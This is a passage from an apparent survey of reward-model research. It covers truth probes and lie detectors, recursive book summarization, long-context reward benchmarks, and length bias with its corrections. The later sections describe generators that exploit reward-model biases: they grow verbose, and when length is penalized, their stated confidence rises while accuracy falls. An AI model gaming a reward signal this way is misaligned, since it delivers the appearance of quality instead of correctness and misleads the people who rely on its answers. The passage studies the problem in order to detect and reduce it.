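Canavan and colleagues trained one probe with both the CCS loss on the hard items and the ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. The unlabelled hard items should show which features are prominent, and the easy labels should rule out the ones other than truth. But the number comparisons didn't mention professors, so their labels gave no evidence about whether to trust a professor.

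They also built ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Some used random directions, and others used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. One version weighted each probe by its AUROC on the number comparisons, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. Only the ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more than politics on LIAR, and they failed on Civil Comments. No method did reliably well across the tests.

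A few labels on the target task can help, as Clymer and colleagues also found. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to predict how different groups of people would answer survey questions. The researchers then got human labels for the four answers the model was least certain about and ran ICM again. Accuracy improved substantially for the three groups with the worst results, by 33% for Nigeria, but did not change significantly for the others.

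Better-chosen easy labels may help even more. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on items where truth conflicts with another feature. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score the correct "(13)", which ignores the formatting instruction, above the incorrect "[11]", which follows it. A probe trained on simple facts had an AUROC of 0.105, so it nearly always scored the incorrect answer higher. The researchers then trained a probe on similar facts plus yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and its AUROC was 1.000.

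That perfect score is unsurprising, because the new training questions targeted this mistake. The new probe also scored higher than the earlier one, 0.976 compared with 0.885, on a less similar test in which the model was prompted to play a character such as a flat-earther. The added questions were all easy to label, and they worked because they separated truth from obedience, which go together in ordinary easy examples. Developers can do this only for misleading features they know about, and von Klinski and colleagues think more remain to be found. On a newer model, one of the existing probes scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known misleading features, but only 0.171 on the role-playing test.

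### What carries over to preference reward models

The size of the losses probably does not carry over to deployment, because number comparisons are much further from political statements than a developer's labelled comparisons usually are from deployed outputs. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth probes transfer much less well when judging a statement takes several steps of reasoning, and that transfer depends on the layer. Canavan and colleagues took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on GSM8K, which may have put the easy-to-hard probe at a disadvantage.

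They also did not test supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers usually train reward models and could transfer better or worse than a probe.

The problem of missing information does carry over. If the confident expert is right in every labelled comparison, the labels can't separate correctness from the expert's approval, and training more layers doesn't change that. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that separating the features that should affect the score from those that should not can make reward models substantially less sensitive to length and sycophantic bias. The method still requires some way to tell the two kinds of features apart.

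Overconfidence is also likely to carry over to reward models. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives every output a score, including answers to questions that have no right answer. If developers discard the pairs that raters found impossible to compare, as Christiano and colleagues did, the model gets no examples in which the two scores should be equal. Keeping those pairs as ties, with a target probability of 0.5, would be equivalent to the method that worked for the supervised probe.

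Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on preference models, having tested their reward models on RewardBench. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the base, the model trained on 5,000 human labels had higher average accuracy than the one trained with ICM. On difficult chat and mathematics, two of the hardest parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on those human labels reached 66%.

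## From short texts to long ones: summaries, books and long answers

Length can make a comparison hard even when the subject is familiar. Most people can compare two summaries of a Reddit post within minutes, but they have to read a whole novel before they can compare two summaries of it.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

Reward models did well in an early test of transfer to a new kind of text, though the summaries were all short. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using only posts whose writers had summarized them in 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on these comparisons, then tested them without further training on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The table shows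 how often each judge agreed with a labeler's choice.

| Judge | Reddit summaries (%) | News summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 69.7 | 66.5 |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 67.5 | 64.8 |
| Rule: choose the longer summary | 56.9 | 62.4 |

The larger reward model agreed with labelers 3.2 percentage points less often on news than on Reddit posts. The labelers' agreement with one another fell by slightly more, 3.9 points, so the reward model did no worse on news relative to people. This comparison is rough because the labelers' figure for news has a standard error of 4.3 points.

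The paper's main text gives the smaller model's agreement rate on news as 62.4%. The full table lists 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for the length rule, so the main text probably repeats the wrong entry. The length rule came within about four points of the larger reward model on news, so part of that model's success there may come from a preference for longer summaries that it shares with labelers.

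The test is also weak evidence about length. The news summaries averaged about 300 characters, or roughly 50 words, so the reward models never scored a long summary.

Stiennon and colleagues also used the larger reward model to train a summarizer on Reddit posts. Labelers rated its news summaries 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for a model that had only imitated Reddit summaries and 5.40 for one that had imitated news summaries. The news summaries that the last model imitated were a low standard, scoring 5.54, while copying the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23.

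### Summarizing a book in pieces

Several of the same researchers then moved on to whole books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, divided the task into pieces that a person could judge quickly:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each.
2. A model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
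3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the joined text.
4. The process repeats, with up to eight summaries joined at a time, until one summary is left. This usually takes four rounds of summarizing in all.

The same model, a version of GPT-3, wrote the summaries in every round. Labelers first wrote examples for it to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

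Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized. After the first round, that text was made up of earlier summaries, so labelers didn't have to read the book. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours on average, and reading it and writing a summary took over 50 times as long as one of these short tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time needed for 100,000 labels on pieces of books would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books.

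To test the finished summaries, two paid labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The books were too new to be in the model's training data. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some summaries written by people got the same scores, but people's summaries were significantly better on average.

Training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the one summary that combines them worked about as well as training on the whole book. Those make up about a twentieth of the tasks in an average book. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the method makes all the tasks alike. In each one, the model gets a few pages at most and writes a paragraph. The reward model never has to score a summary against a whole book, so the experiment can't show whether a reward model could handle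 long inputs.

The whole-book summaries scored much lower than the summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes accumulate with each round of summarizing. If each round keeps an important fact 90% of the time, the fact survives four rounds only about 66% of the time.

### Errors that no single piece shows

Some mistakes in a summary can't be found by reading only the passage it summarizes. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and described a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who had read only that passage would have no reason to object.

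Other errors are omissions that seem sensible at the time. A good summary of the second chapter of a mystery may leave out a seemingly trivial detail that later identifies the murderer, and no later round of summarising can restore it. Love or resentment can also build up through many moments, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the summary of the book may lack one of its main themes. The book summary can therefore be wrong even when every label is correct for its piece of the text.

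Errors also pass from one round to the next. Labelers' most frequent complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong ones. If the summary of a passage contains such a mistake, a faithful summary of that summary repeats it and deserves a good rating under the instructions.

Collecting more labels in the later rounds did not solve the problem. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. The last model trained on all the rounds was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not establish why. They suggest that labelers could use the earlier summaries as an aid but consult the original text when necessary, so that their ratings would again be based on the book.

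### Long documents: Long-RewardBench and LongRM

The GPT-3 models in this work could take in only 2,048 tokens. Many newer models can take in a whole book, so a reward model can in principle judge a summary against the full text. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench to test this. The benchmark has 1,900 items with up to 128,000 tokens of context. The tasks are answering questions about documents, summarizing, citing sources, learning from examples in the prompt, coding, mathematics and safety. In 1,000 of the items the reward model chooses between two responses, and in the other 900 it ranks two to four.

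Tang and colleagues labelled the responses without needing anyone to read the documents. They scored responses with automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary. They also produced many of the worse responses by damaging the input, for example by removing the document that contained the answer.

They mainly tested generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict and an explanation, whereas scalar reward models output only a number. A first experiment tested four generative models on two kinds of task. Most did well on contexts below 1K tokens, and the best was almost always right. At 4K tokens, all four scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The table shows accuracy on pairs from the full benchmark.

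| Context length | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-8B, before LongRM training | Qwen3-8B, after LongRM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 74.9 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 53.9 | 60.3 |
| 8K | 59.7 | 57.1 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 51.8 |
| 16K | 44.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 34.9 | 55.5 |
| 32K | 32.8 | 64.2 | 56.5 | 23.4 | 53.3 |
| 64K | 45.7 | 69.8 | 64.7 | 44.8 | 64.7 |
| 128K | 36.5 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 25.2 | 87.0 |
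| Average | 49.0 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 38.4 | 62.1 |

Guessing alone can't explain scores far below 50%, because a model that guessed would still be right about half the time. Tang and colleagues found that many of the models' outputs did not follow the required format, and that some explanations contradicted the verdict. In the first experiment, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task at 128K, probably because it produced no usable verdicts.

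The mix of tasks changes with length, so the high scores at 128K don't show that longer documents are easier to judge. Questions about a single document make up about 4% of the benchmark's items at 4K and 45% at 128K. Comparing models at the same length is therefore safer than comparing one model at different lengths.

LongRM is a two-stage training method for such models. The first stage needs reliable labels for long inputs, which even strong models often misjudge. Tang and colleagues pick out the passages that matter for the verdict and have a strong model judge the responses using only those. They then train the reward model to reach the same verdict from the full text. In effect, they label an easy version of the item and use that label for the hard version. This works when a few passages are enough to judge the responses, as in most factual questions, but it would not work for a theme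 that runs through a whole novel.

In the second stage, several strong models score each response separately and explain their scores. Training then favours explanations that agree with the majority's verdict. Both stages together take at most 36 hours on eight GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Qwen3-8B's score on the whole benchmark rose from 31.3 to 43.9, above Llama-3.3-70B (37.8), Gemini 2.5 Pro (40.9) and Qwen2.5-72B (42.7). The claim that an 8B model beats models of around 70B rests on these scores. Qwen3-8B's lead over Qwen2.5-72B comes from the ranking items, but Qwen2.5-72B remained ahead on pairs, as the table shows.

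It is also unclear how far 43.9 is above guessing. Tang and colleagues give 37.5 as the score for guessing, which assumes that a ranking counts as correct only if every response is in the right position. But their appendix defines the score as the share of responses in the right position. By that definition, guessing would score about 43.4, and the trained model's overall result would be hardly better than guessing.

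Scalar reward models did better even without training on long inputs. Two of them, each with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.6 and 50.1 on the whole benchmark, and training on long inputs added only two to three points. The better one chose correctly in about 72% of pairs before this training, compared with about 61% for Qwen3-8B after it. Much of the collapse at 4K tokens therefore seems to come from having to write a verdict after a long input, and less from a general inability of reward models to use long inputs.

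However, models that don't have to write a verdict can still do worse on long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 with 14 decision models, which return probabilities in a single pass and write no text. On ordinary comparisons, five of them did about as well as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but on long inputs even the strongest trailed it by 10 to 12 points. Inputs that exceeded a model's length limit counted as wrong answers, which may explain part of the gap.

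*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tests something closer to the book method. It had 13 language models judge the notes that another model keeps while it works through a long text in segments. Unlike the labelers in the book project, the judges also got the original text. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 74.75%. On tasks that required reasoning about long documents, it was right in more than 90% of pairs when the worse notes came from an input with crucial information removed, but in only about half when the worse notes contained added irrelevant material.

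### Long answers: Long-form RewardBench

In Long-RewardBench the length comes from the context. Long answers add a further difficulty, because the reward model has to weigh the qualities of many pages in a single score. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains responses that average about 3,000 tokens and are at least 200 tokens long. They cover five categories: general questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning.

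For reasoning, each item pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. For the other categories, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and scored the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen response was better than each of three rejected ones. A reward model gets the item right only if it prefers the chosen response to all three, so guessing scores 25%. Because models supplied these labels, the benchmark can't test for faults that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both fail to detect. The chosen responses are also longer on average in every category, which would help a reward model that favours length.

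Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do significantly worse on long answers than on general ones. The table compares five models on this benchmark, on RewardBench and on RewardBench 2.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Long-form RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 95.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 94.3 | 75.3 | 69.9 |
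| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | 90.2 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | generative | 86.7 | 64.9 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | generative | 84.2 | 64.7 | 69.0 |

Scores on long answers are much lower than on the original RewardBench, but length explains little of the drop. The change of format explains part of it, because the original uses pairs, and picking the best of four responses is harder than picking the better of two. But a model that gets 95% of pairs right would still pick the correct response over three similar alternatives at least 85% of the time. RewardBench 2 also has four responses per item, mostly of ordinary length. Across the 22 models that Huang and colleagues list, scores on long answers average only 1.5 points below those on RewardBench 2, and seven of the models do better on long answers. Most of the drop therefore comes from harder comparisons in general.

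Scalar models did well except on reasoning, where most got around 70% of pairs right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90.2%. As in the earlier mathematics tests, writing out the reasoning before the verdict seems to help.

### Three ways that length causes failure

A reward model may fail on long texts because it was trained only on shorter ones. Huang and colleagues tested this by making 30,000 new comparisons, dividing them into four groups by length and training separate reward models on each group. The scalar models did about equally well on the benchmark whichever group they trained on, while the generative models did better after training on longer responses. This agrees with the LongRM results, in which training on long texts helped generative models far more than scalar ones.

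A longer context window alone is not enough. Tang and colleagues extended one generative reward model from 32K to 128K tokens in two standard ways. Both made it somewhat better at judging long inputs but significantly worse at judging short ones. LongRM training avoided most of this loss in the same model by including short comparisons, although Qwen3-8B still fell from 81.5% to 78.1% on the original RewardBench.

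An error can also lower the score less in a longer text. Suppose a false statement lowers the score of a 1,000-token answer by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an otherwise identical answer without the error wins with a probability of 0.88. If the reward model in effect averages quality over the text, the same statement lowers the score of an 8,000-token answer by only 0.25, and the probability falls to 0.56. If it instead adds up the quality of the parts, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for robot movements, the error lowers the score by 2 in both answers.

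Huang and colleagues measured dilution with a "needle-in-a-haystack" test. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1K to 8K tokens, to each of 100 prompts. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of an answer and a similar but correct or harmless one at the same place in another. The copies were otherwise identical, so the test isolates the effects of length and position much better than the main benchmark does.

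GPT-4o found errors fairly reliably in answers of 1K to 2K tokens but generally did worse as the answers grew longer. It also did worse on errors in the middle than on those near the beginning or end. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model was much less affected by length, but did best when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the two answers in each training pair differ mostly in their later parts. Another possible reason is that scalar models usually compute the score from the last token, which may give later text more influence. The test covered only one model of each type, so other models may behave differently.

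For a developer, how an error's position affects detection may matter more than average accuracy. Training a generator against a reward model that misses errors in the middle of an answer does little to discourage them, and long answers have more text in the middle.

The third problem is that long texts need qualities that short ones hardly test, such as coherence from one chapter to the next. Stiennon and colleagues tested a small part of this by shuffling the first three sentences of a post. Their 6.7B reward model scored the original order higher 75.5% of the time and their 1.3B model 68.1%, so both made errors even with only three sentences to order.

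Wu and colleagues report that the book summaries often read like a list of events, even though coherence was one of the criteria labelers used for every piece. A long summary can lack coherence even when each of its paragraphs is coherent. More training on the final round might have helped in theory, but reinforcement learning proved difficult there.

Of the three causes, this one has the least direct evidence. The needle test uses single false or harmful statements, and many of the worse responses in Long-RewardBench come from missing or distracting information. Coherence probably affects some of the choices in Long-form RewardBench, but the benchmark doesn't score it separately. One could test this directly by reordering the sections of a long report, or by making its conclusion contradict an earlier section, while leaving every paragraph sound on its own.

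Some developers build separate rewards for long writing instead of using one general score. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with rewards for length, writing quality and format. The length reward is 1 within a target range and falls in proportion outside it. If the range starts at 2,000 words, a 1,000-word text gets 0.5. The method puts the three rewards on a common scale before averaging them, which keeps length and format from outweighing quality. The paper describes the combined reward as a practical but incomplete proxy for the quality of long texts.

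## Length as a false sign of quality

*LongWriter-Zero* gives length its own reward, so the developer decides how long a text should be. Most reward models instead learn a preference about length from their training comparisons, in which the longer response wins somewhat more than half the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this in three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. The longer response won 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (answers to open-ended questions, compared by raters), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers, labeled by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues).

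Raters favor longer answers partly because those answers often contain more. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters also find complex answers hard to check and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. If so, the labels are probably most skewed toward length on the answers that are hardest to judge.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score difference for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The longer response had won in most of the pairs the model confidently got right, and the shorter response had won in most of those it confidently got wrong. Length is easy to learn, and it can dominate the scores when the model learns little else.

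A reward model may learn to favour length even when its training labels don't favour longer answers overall. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a reward model on data where the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707). The scores it gave to answers on a standard benchmark still rose with length (a correlation of 0.53). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a few very long rejected responses could account for the difference in averages, and some of the longer benchmark answers may be better.

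Their experiment on formatting is clearer. They added pairs of responses that were identical except that one was in bold, and labeled the bold one as better. These made up only 0.7% of the training pairs, but the reward model trained on them preferred bold text 89% of the time, compared with 49% without them.

### How a small skew grows

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, one long and one short, and raters choose the long one 56% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that fits these labels scores the long answer higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. If a generator writes each answer half the time, best-of-n returns the short one only when all n samples are short.

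The optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β gives each answer a probability proportional to the generator's original probability times e^(score/β). The odds of a long answer therefore rise from 1 to e^(0.24/β).

| Stage | Long answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 56 |
| Best of 4 | 94 |
| Best of 8 | 99.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 92 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.04 | 99.8 |

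Real samples also differ in quality, which weakens the effect in best-of-n. If quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale, the sample picked from 64 is long only about 64% of the time. The figures for reinforcement learning stay the same if quality is unrelated to length, though training may stop well before the optimum.

### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues used β = 0.04 in their standard PPO runs on 7-billion-parameter language models. Average output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted the outputs into 20-token bins and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. The average gain within bins, divided by the total gain, estimates the share of the gain that did not come from longer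 outputs.

They then replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close the output was to a target length. They also sampled eight outputs from the starting model and kept the longest. Language models that simulate human raters compared each system's outputs with the starting model's.

| Dataset | Share of reward gain not due to length (%) | Win rate, learned reward (%) | Win rate, length-only reward (%) | Win rate, longest of 8 (%) |
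|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2.0 | 58 | 56 | 48 |
| Stack | 53.4 | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| RLCD | 27.2 | 63 | 64 | 52 |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because outputs before and after training rarely fell into the same length bin. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

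The simulated raters may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the length-only result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only system but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the generator had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The learned reward models therefore added little to what a length target and a KL penalty achieved.

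### Balancing the data and penalizing length

The most direct remedy is to remove the skew toward longer responses from the labels. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for every size of length difference, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but pairwise accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, below the 55.7% from always choosing the longer answer. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved (0.67 to 0.62). The method succeeded on Stack, where the generator trained with the balanced reward model wrote much shorter answers than the generator trained with the standard one (148 tokens against 257) and won 57% of comparisons between the two.

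Adding data worked better for accuracy, which stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets, while the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. The added pairs ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. Since preferred answers tend to be longer, these pairs weaken the link between length and winning. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, presents a more targeted version that generates pairs designed to separate content from verbosity.

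Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a fixed amount per token from its score. At 0.001 per token, 300 extra tokens lower the score by 0.3, whether they are padding or a necessary part of a proof. Li and colleagues tried this penalty with two generators. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 61.4% for one and rose from 55.7% to 56.5% for the other. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty scaled to the spread of the rewards, and training then failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets.

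### Separate outputs for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, let the reward model learn about length and then discard what it learned. Their model has two output layers, or heads, which share the same internal representation. One produces a length score and the other a quality score, and the sum of the two has to fit the human comparisons. The loss also includes

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

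so training pushes the first correlation towards zero and the second towards 1. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads from overlapping. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

This reduced the correlation between reward and length to −0.03, while pairwise accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar output lengths, GPT-4 and a small group of students preferred generators trained with the quality score to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

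The overall accuracy hides a large imbalance, because the better response was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model was right on 86.8% of those pairs, but on only 39.3% of the pairs where the better response was shorter. With two heads, the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%. The quality score was still worse than guessing when the better response was shorter, even though it had almost no correlation with length across the whole test set. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since longer responses often contain more, and pairs where the shorter response is better may be harder to judge.

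Li and colleagues tried to remove length from the reward model's internal representation. They trained a small classifier to predict from this representation which of two responses was longer, and the loss penalized the reward model when the classifier succeeded. The correlation with length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. Yet average benchmark accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, and the outputs were about 10% shorter than the original generator's.

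### Correcting process reward models

Process reward models also have a length bias. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps in mathematical solutions without changing the reasoning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite it more wordily. The longer versions got higher scores.

The correction is counterfactual: it tries to estimate the score a step would get from its length and style if it were not correct, and subtracts that. A second network, the bias estimator, reads a version of the step blurred with random noise, which should hide the meaning more than the length. If r is the original score, s the estimator's output (between 0 and 1) and ℓ the number of tokens, then

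corrected score = r·s − c·s − α·ℓ

where c and α are constants. The two networks train together, with one term that discourages r from following length and another that encourages the estimator to follow it. The second term uses the square of the correlation, so it doesn't determine whether s rises or falls with length. Only the final term, an ordinary length penalty, is certain to lower the score of a longer step.

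Zheng and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313 tokens. The length penalty alone reduced the average length to 495 tokens and left accuracy unchanged. Without the penalty, the two jointly trained networks reached 48.2% accuracy, also with an average of 495 tokens, so most of the accuracy gain did not depend on the penalty. Combining the penalty with a separately trained bias estimator gave 48.0% accuracy and cut the length to 370 tokens, much further than either did alone. With two weaker generators, the full method added 1.0 point or less on MATH500.

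Most of the methods designed for ordinary reward models made this process reward model less accurate. Length matters differently for a single step than for a whole answer, and removing words from a step can remove its reasoning.

### When the correction goes too far

Many developers now curate their training data to avoid favouring long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether this had worked in five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public leaderboard. For each GSM8K problem, they collected a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). They then had a language model pad the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often with and without the padding.

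None of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa was close to guessing when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer once that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often scored a short wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was long. A grade-school problem doesn't need a 477-word answer, so it may be reasonable to score the padded version lower, but not to score it below a wrong answer. Some of the padding may also have introduced mistakes, since the model that wrote it had only 8 billion parameters.

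Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of bias in the same way. They averaged the reward model's internal activations separately over padded and unpadded correct answers, took the difference between the two averages as a length direction, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gaps in the GSM8K test. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. However, the same kind of correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

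A correlation between score and length can hide overcorrection when it pools answers to different prompts. Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the newer models that penalized padding, still tended to give longer responses higher scores across RewardBench 2, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.27. If answers to coding prompts are long and score well while answers to trivia prompts are short and score badly, the pooled correlation can be positive even when the model prefers the shorter of any two answers to the same prompt.

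*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. Across prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, the method reduced one model's best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points.

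Optimization can exploit a leftover length bias in either direction. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on mathematics using the scores of a critic, a model that predicts whether a solution will be correct. A critic doesn't learn from preference comparisons, but its scores can also be biased by length, and this one favoured short solutions. With no correction for that bias, the generator's solutions became 35% shorter, and with the full correction they became 34% longer. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME started at 21.2% and ended at 17.1% with no correction. With the full correction, it reached 29.2% during training but ended at 16.2%.

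The remedy that lasted was a pass/fail reward. A solution earned 1 if its corrected score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising the score further earned no extra reward. Solution length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 training steps.

### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

A length correction can work as intended and still make the generator worse, because optimization shifts to another feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

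| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions (%) | 56 | 41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same after training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions was the same with and without the penalty, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

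The proposed explanation is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models give hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues found support for the second part. When they put an expression of uncertainty in front of the correct answer, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%.

This experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than of how it did so. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may leave the generator less room to recall a fact before committing to it. The reward model already penalized padding in Fein and colleagues' test, so some of the damage may be overcorrection, with the rise in confidence as a side effect.

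Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They constructed cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, and therefore the same test scores, but different starting generators. Training improves one generator and harms another because the result depends on what each tends to write. Measuring true quality and the other suspect features on the trained generators' own outputs is enough to distinguish these cases. None of the 30 published papers on bias correction that they surveyed reported all of these measurements.

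### When length is real information

Length is legitimate evidence of quality when the extra text gives the reader something useful, such as a missing step, a source or a warning about an exception. It can also be evidence against an answer. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the share of correct solutions fell from 0.92 for the shortest tenth to 0.14 for those that reached the length limit. The critic's average score fell similarly, from 0.88 to 0.13, so that drop alone doesn't show a bias against length. But the score also fell among correct solutions under the limit, from 0.92 to 0.61 as they grew longer, which does show a bias.

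Fein and colleagues aim for length to make no difference to the score when correctness is the same. This is a more sensible target than zero correlation between score and length. An accurate reward model will favour longer answers wherever they tend to be better, so forcing the correlation to zero makes the model less accurate.

Whether extra length is useful also depends on how long the answers already are. Raters who compare 50-word answers with 200-word ones may rightly prefer the longer ones most of the time. Their labels provide no evidence about whether 8,000 words are better than 2,000, so a reward model that learns to prefer length from them can be biased when it scores long answers.

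### Testing for bias in both directions

Before using a reward model on longer outputs, a developer can test it on tasks with known answers, using correct and incorrect responses at two lengths. The longer versions should add only padding, and they should be as long as the outputs the model will have to score. Two of the comparisons reveal the direction of the bias:

| Comparison | If the model favours length | If the model penalizes length |
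|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer against long wrong answer | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Long correct answer against short wrong answer | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |

Fein and colleagues padded only the correct answers. Padding the wrong answers too would show whether a model that favours length scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one, which is the failure that matters most for long outputs. Adding a third version of the correct answer, lengthened with material the task needs, would show whether a correction for length bias has also stopped the model from rewarding useful detail.

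Ordinary held-out comparisons can also help if the developer reports accuracy separately for pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, as Chen and colleagues did. Correlations between reward model scores and length are informative only when calculated across responses to the same prompt, preferably responses from the model that the developer plans to train.

The last check is to optimize against the reward model on a small scale. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two different generators, and measuring accuracy, length, stated confidence and sycophancy before and after. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) suggests adding other features that are easy to measure, since reward models can also favour bold text, exclamation marks and answers with many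 paragraphs. A clean result rules out substitution only for the features measured.

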